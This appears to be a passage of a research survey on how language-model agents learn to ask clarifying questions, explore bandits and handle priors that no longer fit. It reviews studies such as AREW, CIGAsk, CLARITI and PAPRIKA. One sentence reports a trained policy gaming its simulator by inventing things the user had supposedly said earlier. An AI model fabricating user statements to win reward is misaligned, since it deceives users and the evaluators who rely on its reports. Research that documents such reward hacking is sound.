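The constants α, β₁ and β₂ depend on the problem, and the bounds omit terms that shrink faster than η. In the first line, how well the agent uses answers limits how fast its questions can improve. In the second, the quality of its questions and how well it already uses answers limit how fast its use of answers can improve. If both skills are ten times weaker, the limit on learning is ten times lower. This is the circularity of the two-parameter model in the case where questions are free.

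The theorem gives a minimum time to escape the low-skill region, so it predicts slow learning, not a permanent trap. It also assumes that an agent's skill at updating limits how much evidence it absorbs, which is already close to the conclusion. The theorem describes the mechanism precisely, but only experiments can show whether that mechanism slows learning in a given language model.

The remedy that Zou and colleagues propose, AREW, labels individual steps. A question gets +1 if it brings out new evidence and −1 if it does not. A step in which the agent updates its belief gets +1 or −1 depending on whether its stated confidence in the correct answer rose or fell. If an episode has P positive and N negative steps, AREW changes the advantage A that the policy gradient uses for each step:

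positive step: A + λ/P  negative step: A − λ/N

where λ sets the strength. With two informative questions and three useless ones, each informative question gains λ/2 and each useless one loses λ/3. These changes add up to zero, so AREW moves credit within an episode without adding any. If every question in an episode is useless, there is nothing to move and AREW has no effect.

The table gives average test scores on seven of the nine tasks. In the "partial" versions of preference estimation, each comparison covers only two or three attributes. FloDial is a set of troubleshooting conversations.

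| Task | Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | Qwen2.5-7B, PPO with AREW | Llama-3.1-8B, PPO | Llama-3.1-8B, PPO with AREW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, partial, 2 attributes | 24.0 | 49.3 | 27.3 | 54.7 |
| Preferences, partial, 3 attributes | 18.3 | 80.3 | 11.0 | 77.7 |
| Preferences, full, 8 attributes | 30.5 | 47.9 | 55.2 | 61.3 |
| Preferences, full, 6 attributes | 32.0 | 44.5 | 6.0 | 54.7 |
| MediQ | 50.5 | 61.3 | 63.5 | 70.8 |
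| FloDial, easy | 37.3 | 41.0 | 24.3 | 44.3 |
| FloDial, hard | 21.3 | 42.3 | 31.0 | 49.0 |

Labeling the questions alone produced much of this improvement. For example, it raised Llama's score on the three-attribute task from 11 to 73. Question labels are also easier to produce in practice, because anyone can see whether a reply contains something new, whereas belief labels require the true answer.

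A robustness test is a reason for caution about the smaller gains. Zou and colleagues randomly flipped some of the labels on the three-attribute task with Qwen. The score fell from 80 to 40 with 10% of labels flipped, but was 65 with 20% flipped. With half of them flipped, the labels carry no information, yet the score was 12 points above plain PPO. Results evidently vary a lot from run to run, though probably not by enough to explain gains of 60 points.

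The other two tasks come from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which an agent fixes telecom problems. In the version with a simulated user, Qwen2.5-14B trained with plain PPO learned to get the user to carry out the repairs and used its own tools less and less. This solved some problems, but not those that needed a repair on the company's side. After 70 training steps, the average reward was 0.50 with AREW and 0.20 with plain PPO. The agent trained with plain PPO did worse because it settled too early on the easiest source of reward, not because it talked to the user too little.

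### Greedy players

Bandits are an easier test, because every pull brings a payoff. *LLMs Are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) begins by testing untrained Gemma2 models on them. In games with ten arms and 50 pulls, the 2B model tried 40% of the arms on average, and the 9B and 27B models tried 65%. After about ten pulls, the models rarely tried a new arm and mostly stayed with the best one found so far. When one arm appeared many times in its history, the 2B model also tended to pick that arm again, even if the payoff was low. It chose the most frequent arm 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the 27B model.

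The larger 27B model was still greedy. Schmied and colleagues asked it to write out UCB, the rule that favours less-tried arms, calculate the rule's values and act on them. Its calculations identified the right arm in 87% of cases, but it pulled the best of the arms it had already tried nearly three times as often as the arm that UCB recommended. The agents that named an answer while still listing several possibilities similarly failed to act on what they had worked out.

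The researchers then trained the 2B and 9B models with a version of PPO. The training reward was the arm's reward on each pull, with a penalty for replies that contained no valid choice. After training, both models lost less reward to bad pulls. The 2B model's coverage of the arms fell at first and then rose, ending 12% higher than before training. After histories with few repetitions, it picked the most frequent arm 35% of the time, down from 70%. So the models learned some exploration from the task reward, but they still explored too little. Adding 1 to the 2B model's reward each time it pulled an untried arm raised its coverage from 50% to 70%. Making models try every arm once at the start also helped a great deal, which suggests that they could choose well once they had the information.

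*When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of teaching exploration to Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The models were shown how often they had pulled each arm and its average payoff, so they did not have to work these out from a long history. One version learned by supervised imitation of written UCB calculations. Three others learned through PPO with different rewards. The first reward was the payoff itself. The second was the chosen arm's true average payoff, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, which removes the randomness of individual payoffs but requires the trainer to know the true averages. The third was 1 whenever the model chose the same arm as UCB.

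The 7B models trained on five-armed games of 50 pulls. The table shows their results in 64 games of 300 pulls. A player "abandons" the best arm if it never pulls that arm in the second half of the game.

| Player | Average payoff | Pulls of the best arm | Games in which it abandons the best arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the best average so far | 1.01 | 71.7% | 25.0% |
| Posterior sampling | 1.00 | 78.5% | 0% |
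| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 4.7% |
| Qwen before training | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0% |
| PPO, rewarded with the payoff | 1.01 | 79.8% | 4.7% |
| PPO, rewarded with the true average | 1.01 | 81.1% | 6.2% |
| PPO, rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 9.4% |
| Supervised imitation of UCB | 1.05 | 81.3% | 6.2% |

Training on payoffs alone brought the 7B model up to the level of posterior sampling, which is a success for task reward. Chen and colleagues warn, however, that the higher averages hide a new failure, because every trained model sometimes abandoned the best arm and the untrained model never did. The warning is reasonable but rests on few cases, since 4.7% of 64 games is three games and 9.4% is six. The model trained on payoffs abandoned the best arm no more often than UCB did.

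The model rewarded for matching UCB abandoned the best arm most often, and its written reasoning helps explain why. UCB adds a bonus of C√(ln t / N) to an arm's average, where t is the number of pulls so far and N is how many of them went to that arm. The model replaced ln t with ln(N + 1). With C at 0.5, an arm pulled twice has a UCB bonus of 0.70 after 50 pulls and 0.84 after 300, so UCB eventually tries it again. In the model's formula, the bonus stays at 0.37 until the model pulls the arm again. Late in a game, UCB nearly always picks the arm with the best average, so a model can match most of UCB's choices without learning how UCB explores.

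Abandoning an arm can be reasonable. With few pulls left, even an ideal Bayesian player gives up on an arm that has done badly, and occasionally that arm is the best one. A player trained only on 50-pull games has good reason to give up earlier than a player expecting 300 pulls.

The 3B model failed more clearly. Training on the true averages did not make it choose the best arm more often, but it did learn when rewarded for matching UCB. It was therefore able to play better but did not learn to do so from task reward.

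### The same questions for every user

Learning is harder for an assistant that asks about preferences, because it finds out only at the end whether its questions helped. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO to find out how simulated users wanted a problem explained, for instance formally or with everyday examples. The assistant asks five questions and predicts the user's preferences, then GPT-4.1 writes an explanation to match the prediction. The only reward is a judge's score, given after the conversation, for how well the explanation fits the user.

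They compared this policy with CAPE, their own method, which keeps an explicit belief about the user's preferences. CAPE learns which preferences tend to go together from complete profiles of earlier users. It updates its belief after each answer from a new user, then picks the next question based on uncertainty or expected information gain. Its belief model has about 12,000 parameters.

Bose and colleagues measure whether questions adapt to answers by taking two users with the same conversation so far who answer the current question differently, and checking whether the next question differs. The table shows how often it did, and how well the explanations fitted the users on a scale where 0 means an explanation written without any preferences and 100 means one written from the user's true profile. The "Average profile" method asks no questions and assumes that everyone has the average preferences.

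| Problems | Next question differs: untrained Llama | GRPO | CAPE | Fit: average profile | GRPO | CAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 17% | 21% | 49% | 73 | 71 | 77 |
| Mathematics | 29% | 0% | 39% | 74 | 76 | 80 |
| Social reasoning | 29% | 28% | 62% | 82 | 71 | 87 |
| Common sense | 22% | 22% | 43% | 72 | 55 | 78 |

Untrained Llama's explanations scored between 18 and 31, so GRPO greatly improved the fit. But the trained model's questions were hardly more adaptive in medicine and no more adaptive in the other domains, and in mathematics it asked every user the same list of questions. It had apparently learned what users usually want. In three of the four domains, it did worse than assuming the average profile without asking anything. In one medical problem, it asked eight users with entirely different preferences the same first three questions, and each user answered four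 of the five questions with "I don't have a strong preference".

Bose and colleagues attribute this to the sparse reward. With 15 preferences to choose from and five questions, there are 360,360 possible sequences. They argue that the data needed to learn from this reward can grow exponentially with the number of questions, while learning how preferences go together needs far less data. The real difference may be much smaller for a neural network, as with the factor Liu and colleagues calculated.

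Another possible reason is that adapting the questions helped little in this task. When CAPE chose its questions at random but still updated its belief, it closed 21% of the remaining gap to a perfect profile, compared with 24% when it chose them adaptively. A policy could therefore ask everyone the same questions and still do well if it drew the right conclusions from the answers. The GRPO policy's more serious weakness is that it did not infer the preferences it had not asked about.

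The comparison also doesn't isolate Bayesian inference, because CAPE learned from a separate label for each preference, while GRPO learned from one score per conversation. Adaptive questions are not always useful. CollabLLM, which was trained on simulated future turns and rewarded for interactivity, changed its next question 28% to 44% of the time in this test, but its questions stayed on general topics and its fit was only 20 to 26.

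With more talkative simulated users, the GRPO policy learned to exploit the simulator by making up things the user had supposedly said earlier, which the simulator accepted.

### Rewards that pay for the question itself

Three other projects did get small models to ask useful questions. In all three, the reward depended on the questions, either alone or together with the result.

The reward in *SpeakRL* does not depend on the outcome of the conversation. Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on synthetic booking conversations that contain ambiguities. One part of the reward is for format, and a reply gets the full score only if it contains both a marked passage of reasoning and a marked clarifying question, so this part rewards asking directly. In the other part, a language model grades the question on qualities such as relevance and precision. Success in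 simulated bookings rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and conversations shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8.

A model can thus learn to ask questions that help with the task even though the reward has no term for the task. But Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that the reward doesn't penalize needless questions, so the model has no incentive to learn when not to ask. The training and test data also came from the training portion of the same dialogue collection. DPO, trained on pairs of conversations with and without clarification, reached 45.7%, so reinforcement learning was not essential.

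Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) came closer to rewarding questions for the value of the information they seek. Their model, CLARITI, reads an incomplete report of a software bug and writes questions for the person who reported it. A separate coding agent then tries to fix the bug. Rewarding the fix would have meant running that agent for up to 30 steps for every set of questions, so the researchers measured in advance how strongly each kind of information was associated with success. They used 700 attempts to fix bugs from reports with details removed. Error messages and similar evidence of the failure had the strongest association.

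These measurements set the weights in one quarter of the reward, which favours questions about important information. The other three quarters favour questions that the report does not already answer, that are specific to the bug, and that the user could answer. All four parts are averages or proportions, so asking more questions does not raise the reward unless they are better ones. No part rewards asking in itself, and the model sometimes asks nothing. The importance weights are a rough substitute for the value of information, but they are the same for every bug.

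Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on example questions and then with GRPO. The table shows how many of 250 bugs the coding agent fixed.

| Questions from | Bugs fixed | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B after supervised training | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| CLARITI without the reward for answerable questions | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI without the reward for important information | 32.0% | 2.2 |
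| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by only three bugs, so the two performed about equally, but CLARITI needed far fewer questions. It writes all its questions at once, so the experiment cannot show whether it would adapt later questions to earlier answers.

CIGAsk is the most informative of the three projects about outcome rewards, because Li, Wu and Meng (2026) switched parts of its reward off. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* uses questions about financial tables, such as "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" when the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. The model can ask a simulated user before answering. The basic reward measures how well the final answer matches the correct one.

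A second part of the reward depends on how much the user's replies help the model. For each question the model asks, a frozen copy of it estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply, and the reward includes 0.3 times the difference in log probability. If a reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the reward increases by 0.3 × ln 4, or about 0.42. A third part depends on whether annotators labeled the request ambiguous. If they did, the model gains 0.3 for asking and loses 0.3 for not asking. If they labeled it clear, the model loses 0.3 for asking.

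GRPO started from a Qwen2.5-7B model that had already had supervised training on example conversations with clarifying questions. The table shows the results of training with different parts of the reward.

| Reward | Asks when the request is ambiguous | Asks when it is clear | Match with the correct answer (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |
| Answer only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
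| Answer and information | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Answer and ambiguity labels | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| All three | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

The ambiguity labels directly rewarded asking and account for most of the increase. The reward for information made the questions more useful, but a model receives it only after asking, so it has little effect on a model that rarely asks. A group of attempts that contains no question also gives GRPO no signal about asking. If a model asks 2% of the time and each group has five attempts, about nine in ten groups contain no question.

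The answer reward alone improved the model's answers about as much as the later additions to the reward did, but the model still hardly ever asked. This looks like self-locking, except that asking increased slightly and was more common where it was needed. Each row reports a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

The complete reward also has a flaw, because the model trained with it asks about too many clear requests. About 16% of the requests in this collection are ambiguous. At that rate, the model would ask about roughly 140 ambiguous requests and 218 clear ones in every 1,000, so three in five of its questions would be about requests that annotators considered clear. The penalty of 0.3 was evidently too small to prevent this.

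### What outcome reward achieved alone, and what it may achieve at larger scale

The best evidence for learning to explore from task reward alone comes from the 7B bandit player, whose choices depended on earlier results and whose average payoff matched that of good algorithms. But it received a payoff after every pull and a ready-made summary of its history. The evidence is much weaker for models that were rewarded only for the final result and had to get information from a user. CIGAsk's answer-only version learned to ask on 8.7% of ambiguous requests, the model's questions did not become more informative in Zou and colleagues' work, and Bose and colleagues' GRPO policy adapted to answers little more than the untrained model did, if at all.

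Extra credit for individual steps made a large difference in the experiments with AREW and CIGAsk, as it did with ECHO and verifiable beliefs. SpeakRL and CLARITI are weaker evidence that such credit is necessary, because neither includes a comparison with a model trained by the same algorithm on task success alone. Their rewards worked, but an outcome reward might have worked too.

Larger models are likely to do better. The self-locking theorem applies only to agents that are poor at both asking and using answers, and a frontier model may already be good at one or both when training starts. Most of the results on size also support this expectation. The 7B bandit player learned from a reward that the 3B player learned nothing from, and with the complete CIGAsk reward the 7B model asked on 87% of ambiguous requests, compared with 54% for the 3B model.

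But general ability does not guarantee a good start on every task. Without any training on these tasks, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini scored 75 on MediQ, higher than every trained model in the study. On the two partial versions of preference estimation, it scored 17 and 21, hardly better than the untrained small models. Gemma2 27B sometimes calculated which arm to try but then chose another. Schmied and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to larger models, but call for tests on frontier models.

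The behavior of finished frontier models cannot settle whether outcome rewards lead language models to seek information. Bose and colleagues cite an evaluation in which 29% of frontier models' attempts to find out a user's preferences produced replies that fit those preferences worse than a generic reply would. Those models had been trained in many ways, including on tasks with nothing to ask, so their failures do not show what they would have learned from an outcome reward on conversations with hidden goals.

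The small-model experiments therefore show that an outcome reward can raise a model's score without teaching it to ask questions, but not how often this happens in frontier models. A developer could check for it by running the "Unknown" test before and after training. If accuracy rises as much without the user's answers as with them, the model has learned something other than how to get information from the user.

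## What happens outside the training tasks

Suppose a policy learns, for the users and tasks it trained on, to ask a question exactly when the benefits of asking outweigh the drawbacks. Later users may want different things, and three separate faults can then spoil its behaviour.

The training prior may have the wrong weights because users' current goals all came up in training, but in different proportions. The prior may also leave out the true goal altogether, as when a user wants C but training included only A and B. An exact Bayesian with the same prior would go wrong in both cases, so better optimisation cannot help. The third possible fault is in the network itself, which may respond to unfamiliar inputs in a way that no Bayesian with that prior would.

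### A policy that never finds out it is wrong

The assistant in the earlier example may ask one question, and the answer is correct 90% of the time. If asking reduces the reward by 0.05, the average reward for asking is 0.85, so the best policy asks when it puts the probability that the user wants A between 0.15 and 0.85. A policy trained where 95% of users want A always guesses A, while one trained where 70% want A always asks and follows the answer. The table shows each policy's average reward when the share of users who want A changes after training.

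| Users who now want A | Trained at 95% (guesses A) | Trained at 70% (asks) | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

Where half the users want A, the guessing policy is right half the time, although asking would earn 0.90 minus the penalty for the question. The policy trained at 70% also has the wrong prior there, but it loses nothing because it would act the same way with the correct one. A wrong prior reduces reward only when it changes a decision. Failing to ask when a question is needed loses 0.35 per user, compared with 0.10 for asking unnecessarily.

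The guessing policy also gets no sign that anything has changed, because it receives a request, does A, and ends up with the same history whatever the user wanted. Real users often complain about wrong bookings, but the policy's weights are fixed and its memory clears between users, so only its developers can learn from the complaints.

An assistant that watches users choose for themselves is much safer, because it gets evidence whatever it believes. Suppose it has the same prior of 0.95 on A, the user wants B, and each choice it sees points to the user's real goal 90% of the time. Two choices that point to B raise the assistant's belief in B from 0.05 to 0.32 and then to 0.81. Such evidence can correct any prior that gives the truth some weight, but a policy that doesn't look because of its prior won't get it.

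### How much a wrong prior can cost

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, put a limit on the damage for posterior sampling in bandits. Let ε be the total variation distance between the assumed prior and the true one, meaning the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of tasks. Let H be the number of pulls and B the largest possible gap between the average payoffs of two arms. Using the wrong prior then changes the expected total reward by at most

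2 · H² · ε · B

The proof compares two players, one with each prior. At any pull, their posteriors differ by at most 2ε on average, so the chance that they choose differently is at most 2ε. Over H pulls, the chance that their games diverge is at most 2Hε. If the games diverge, a player can lose up to B on each of the H pulls, which gives the second factor of H.

With ten pulls, payoffs between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 10. With ε = 0.05 the limit is 10, so the bound guarantees nothing. Simchowitz and colleagues construct priors for which posterior sampling loses about H²ε/2 in games with many more arms than pulls, so the H² in the bound is not just an artefact of the proof.

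The bound extends to POMDPs and to other algorithms whose choices change only gradually with the posterior, but not to every Bayesian algorithm. One counterexample is an algorithm that always pulls a particular arm if the prior gives any probability to that arm being the best, so a tiny change in the prior can completely change its behavior. A Bayes-adaptive policy can also switch abruptly, as in the example, where it goes from always asking to never asking as its belief in A passes 0.85.

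A simpler argument still limits how much average return such a policy can lose. Suppose the total return in any task lies between 0 and G. Changing the prior by ε then changes the average return of any fixed policy by at most εG, so a policy that comes within δ of the best possible return in training comes within δ + 2εG of the best possible return afterwards. This bound applies to a trained network as well as to an exact Bayesian, and it grows with the length of the task rather than with its square. The bound is loose, however. When the share of users who want A falls from 95% to 50%, ε is 0.45 and the bound allows a loss of about 0.9, while the actual loss is 0.35.

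All these bounds are about wrong weights. If the new tasks never occurred in training, ε is 1 and the bounds guarantee nothing.

In long tasks, a prior that gives the truth even a small probability is often good enough, because an agent that keeps exploring eventually corrects the prior's errors. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that this "grain of truth" argument is of little use in short tasks, such as recommending articles to a visitor who may soon leave the site. They propose exploring for some episodes to estimate the prior before relying on it. In a bandit with six arms and ten pulls, posterior sampling with a prior estimated from 5,000 exploratory episodes performed nearly as well as with the true prior. The estimate had to include how the arms' payoffs vary together, and performance levelled off much lower when it included only the average payoffs.

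The developers of the guessing assistant could do something similar by making it ask 100 users regardless of its policy. About 86 will answer "A" if 95% of users still want A, but only about 50 will if the share has fallen to half. The test loses 10 units of reward if nothing has changed. If the share has fallen to half, the test shows the developers that switching to asking would gain 0.35 per user from then on.

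*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) bounds the drop in return from training tasks to new ones. Its measure of mismatch shows what has changed, which a single distance between priors doesn't, because it splits into three parts: where episodes start, how the environment responds to actions, and what earns reward. For an assistant, a change in what users want falls under reward, and a change in how carefully they answer falls under the environment's responses. The measure is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can be infinite, so this bound can also become uninformative when training and test tasks differ too much.

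### When a network solves tasks that its prior excludes

If a trained network were exactly Bayesian, it would fail on tasks missing from its training set. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task is a hidden vector w of eight numbers. The transformer sees up to 16 pairs of an input x and a target y = w·x plus noise, and predicts each target from the pairs before it. The researchers drew M vectors from a Gaussian distribution and trained the network only on those, with fresh inputs and noise every time. They then tested it on new vectors from the same Gaussian.

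This setting has two exact Bayesian solutions to compare with the network. One uses the list of training tasks as its prior. It estimates w as a weighted average of the M training vectors,

ŵ = Σᵢ w⁽ⁱ⁾ exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−Eⱼ / 2σ²)

where Eᵢ is the total squared error that training vector i makes on the pairs so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. No estimator does better on the training tasks. The other solution uses the whole Gaussian as its prior, which leads to ridge regression, a standard method that fits w directly and shrinks it slightly towards zero:

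ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here X contains the inputs so far, y the targets, and I is the identity matrix. No estimator does better on new tasks.

For example, training might contain only lines with slopes 1 and 3, while the new line has slope 2.2. With more points, ridge regression approaches 2.2, but the list-based estimator moves towards 3 and stays there, however many points it sees.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the list-based estimator, so it did very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more training tasks, it moved away from that estimator and did much better than it on new tasks. With roughly 2¹⁵ (32,768) training tasks, it predicted new tasks about as well as ridge regression.

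Raventós and colleagues increased the number of examples per task while keeping the set of tasks fixed. Below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, this made the network rely more on the list, as expected. Above the threshold, the extra training surprisingly made the network more like ridge regression, even on the training tasks, where the list-based estimator has a lower loss. The network had to give up some performance on its training objective to solve new tasks.

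One possible explanation is too little training, so the team trained a smaller model, whose threshold lay between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, for four times as long. The threshold did not move. Another is that the transformer cannot store thousands of vectors precisely. To test this, the team used a version of the list-based estimator that blurs each training vector into a small cloud, with the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this estimator, so imprecise memory does not fully explain its success.

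The threshold rose with the dimension of the problem, from about 2¹⁴ tasks in 8 dimensions to 2¹⁵ in 16 and 2¹⁶ in 32. This rise is modest compared with the growth in the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible vectors, which is exponential in the dimension. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse. Making the small model deeper or wider raised the threshold.

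### Evidence for or against the Bayesian account

On one reading, these results count against the claim that training produces Bayes-optimal policies. The proof concerns the network that does best on the training distribution, so the claim also requires training to converge to that network, a premise that Ortega and colleagues called very strong. Above the threshold, the trained network was measurably different from the optimal one, even though prediction was a favourable case, with plentiful gradients and no exploration to learn.

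The results can also support the Bayesian view. Above the threshold, the transformer still behaved like a Bayesian, but its prior was the distribution that the training tasks came from. That prior is better for a policy that has to handle new users. "Non-Bayesian" in the paper's title means that the transformer did not use the list of training tasks as its prior.

Later work supports this second reading but complicates it. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same two kinds of Bayesian predictor in urn-drawing, linear regression and classification tasks. They describe a network in training as a weighted mixture of the two. A predictor gains weight if it explains the data well and loses weight if it is complex. A predictor that memorises tasks becomes more complex with each training task, so having many tasks favours the general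 solution. But the memorising predictor fits the training data better, and this counts for more as training continues. With only three fitted parameters, this model predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training.

Under the model, a network trained on an intermediate number of tasks should first learn the general solution and later lose it. Wurgaft and colleagues observed this, and found that the time before the network lost the general solution grew faster than linearly with the number of tasks.

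Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced the two solutions to different circuits inside small transformers. Their networks predicted sequences from K Markov chains, each with its own probabilities for moving between ten states. The general circuit finds earlier occurrences of the current state and counts which states followed. The memorising circuit identifies which training chain the sequence comes from and retrieves that chain's probabilities.

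They found two thresholds for K instead of one. Below the lower threshold, the memorising circuit forms first during training, and the network never learns the general solution for pairs of states. Above the upper threshold, the network seems unable to store the chains reliably, and the general solution lasts indefinitely. In between, the network generalises for a while and then memorises. As K approaches the upper threshold, the generalising phase lengthens roughly as the inverse square of the remaining distance, so halving the distance makes the phase about four times as long.

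Continued training on a fixed set of tasks may therefore remove the network's ability to handle new ones, even while its training loss improves. Larger networks may be more prone to this, since they can memorise more. Memorising does help when the resulting narrow prior is right, because identifying a familiar chain takes less evidence, and so fewer questions, than estimating a new one from scratch.

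In all of these experiments, the new tasks came from the same wide distribution as the training tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) describes a harder test, in which each regression task is a point on a sphere. The training tasks fill a cap around one pole, and the test tasks lie close to the opposite pole. Transformers solved the test tasks only if the training cap extended at least about 120 degrees from its pole, and this angle was the same in every dimension tested. With a 120-degree cap, the test tasks were still about 55 degrees from the nearest training task. The spread of the training tasks therefore matters as well as their number. The requirement is strict, since a 120-degree cap covers three quarters of the surface of an ordinary sphere.

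None of these networks had to choose its own evidence. A regression model receives its examples automatically, as does the assistant that watches users choose. The results show that a network can infer tasks that were missing from its training set, but a policy that learned never to ask would not receive the evidence it needs to infer them.

A network's departures from the Bayesian solution are not guaranteed to be helpful. Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive*, argue that exact Bayesian prediction becomes intractable when many hypotheses still fit the evidence. Many hypotheses fit at the start of a conversation, when an assistant has to decide whether to ask its first question.

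### Acting on a prior that may be wrong

Even a perfect Bayes-adaptive policy treats its prior as if it were known to be correct. Suppose that in one city exactly 72.5% of users want A, while in another the share is unknown and equally likely to be anywhere from 50% to 95%. The average in the second city is also 72.5%, so an assistant that serves only one user has the same belief about what that user wants, the same expected returns and the same best action in either city. Decision theorists call an agent that does not distinguish between these cases ambiguity-neutral.

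Grau-Moya and colleagues point out in *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) that standard meta-training produces agents of this kind because it rewards only the average return over the task distribution. For the same reason, the agents are risk-neutral, so they value a guaranteed payoff of 0.5 the same as an even chance of 0 or 1.

An ambiguity-averse assistant would give more weight to the worst case. In the city with the unknown share, guessing A might earn as little as 0.50, while asking earns 0.90 minus the penalty for asking, whatever the share is. An assistant that looked only at the worst case would ask whenever the penalty was below 0.40, whereas the neutral assistant asks only when it is below 0.175. This caution would have protected the policy trained where 95% of users wanted A, provided that it had some sign that it was somewhere unfamiliar.

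To give agents a sign that an input is unfamiliar, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained an ensemble of agents and a meta-policy on top of them. Separately trained networks tend to agree on familiar inputs, because they learned from the same data, and can differ more on inputs outside it. A policy with access to this disagreement can learn to treat unfamiliar cases differently. In tests with marbles new to the agents, this training could make them either cautious or bold.

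A cautious assistant won't always prefer to ask. Suppose it knows that 70% of users want A and that their answers are somewhere between 60% and 100% reliable. At the average reliability of 80%, a question is worth asking if it lowers the reward by less than 0.10. In the worst case, following the answer is right only 60% of the time, so a cautious assistant guesses A. Uncertainty about how well users answer therefore makes asking less attractive, even though uncertainty about what they want makes it more attractive. A designer who trains for caution has to decide which uncertainties matter most, and accept lower returns whenever the original prior was right.

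### Whether exploring carries over to new tasks

An assistant facing an unfamiliar task has to look for evidence as well as reason from it. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model can learn to seek evidence as a general skill. Its method, PAPRIKA, uses ten groups of text tasks that require gathering information over several turns. The tasks include twenty questions, Wordle, Mastermind, Battleship, murder mysteries, customer service and a bandit in which the player has 20 pulls to find the best arm.

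PAPRIKA does not use policy gradients. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempts each task many times, usually 20, with enough randomness to vary its strategy. The model then learns by supervised fine-tuning on the best attempts, followed by a form of preference optimisation that compares the best attempt with a randomly chosen worse one. An attempt counts as better if it succeeds where the other fails, or if both succeed and it takes fewer turns. Training on all ten groups of tasks raised the model's average success rate by 47% of its original value. Tajwar and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to work even better, but they lacked the computing resources to try it.

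The transfer test trains a model on nine task groups and measures its success on a tenth. With bandits left out of training, success on them rose from 42.25% to 62.25%. Success also rose on the other reported groups, but only minimally on Mastermind.

This is the best evidence so far that a language model can learn to explore in a way that carries over to different games. Part of the gain may come simply from learning to follow instructions over many turns, because in tasks marked by a program, including the bandit, a reply in the wrong format counts as a failure. The bandit group also had only one test task. The model trained on all ten groups did solve tasks in fewer turns, which better formatting alone would not easily explain. But the player has to gather information to win all of these games, so the tests do not show whether a model learns when a question is not worth asking.

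In earlier work, Qiu and colleagues' students and LaMer's agents transferred what they had learned to tasks outside their training, but Li and colleagues' students hardly did. PAPRIKA may have transferred better than Li's students partly because its training was more varied, with nine groups of tasks rather than two.

### Rewards that training never included

Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, studied two kinds of task variety separately in ColorGrid, a grid of 81 cells in which both the arrangement of the cells and the reward in each cell can change. An agent based on RL² adapted well to new combinations of arrangement and reward function only after training on many of both. When it trained on many of one but few of the other, there was a gap between its training and test performance.

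This is awkward for developers, because new environments are becoming cheap to generate, while good reward functions remain hard to write. Grigsby and colleagues therefore add a component that needs no rewards in training. It learns a list of features φ(s) for each state, and a policy that can pursue any weighted combination of them. Given a few states sᵢ with rewards rᵢ in a new task, it finds the weights z that minimise

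Σᵢ (rᵢ − φ(sᵢ) · z)²

and then acts to maximise φ(s) · z. Their combined method, MetaBFM, can either follow rewards like an ordinary meta-trained agent, infer z in this way, or simply explore. The weights z are an explicit estimate of the goal, which puts MetaBFM closer to the advocates of explicit beliefs than to those who rely on reward alone.

In one test, an agent had to find a hidden goal while wind blew it off course. The training goals lay in three quarters of the map, and the test goals in the remaining quarter. The ordinary agent did badly on the test goals. Its training gave that quarter no probability, so even an ideal Bayesian with that prior would have had no reason to search it. MetaBFM found such goals much more often by inferring z, and it kept improving for more than 20 episodes, although it had trained on only three at a time.

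A simulated walker gave similar results. The agents trained with 10,000 different bodies but were rewarded only for walking forward. When they were tested with rewards for walking backward, crouching or walking in a crouch, the ordinary agent failed to follow the new reward, while MetaBFM improved with practice. On walking forward, the original task, MetaBFM did worse when it inferred z than when it followed rewards in the ordinary way. As with the memorised Markov chains, the narrower method was better on familiar tasks.

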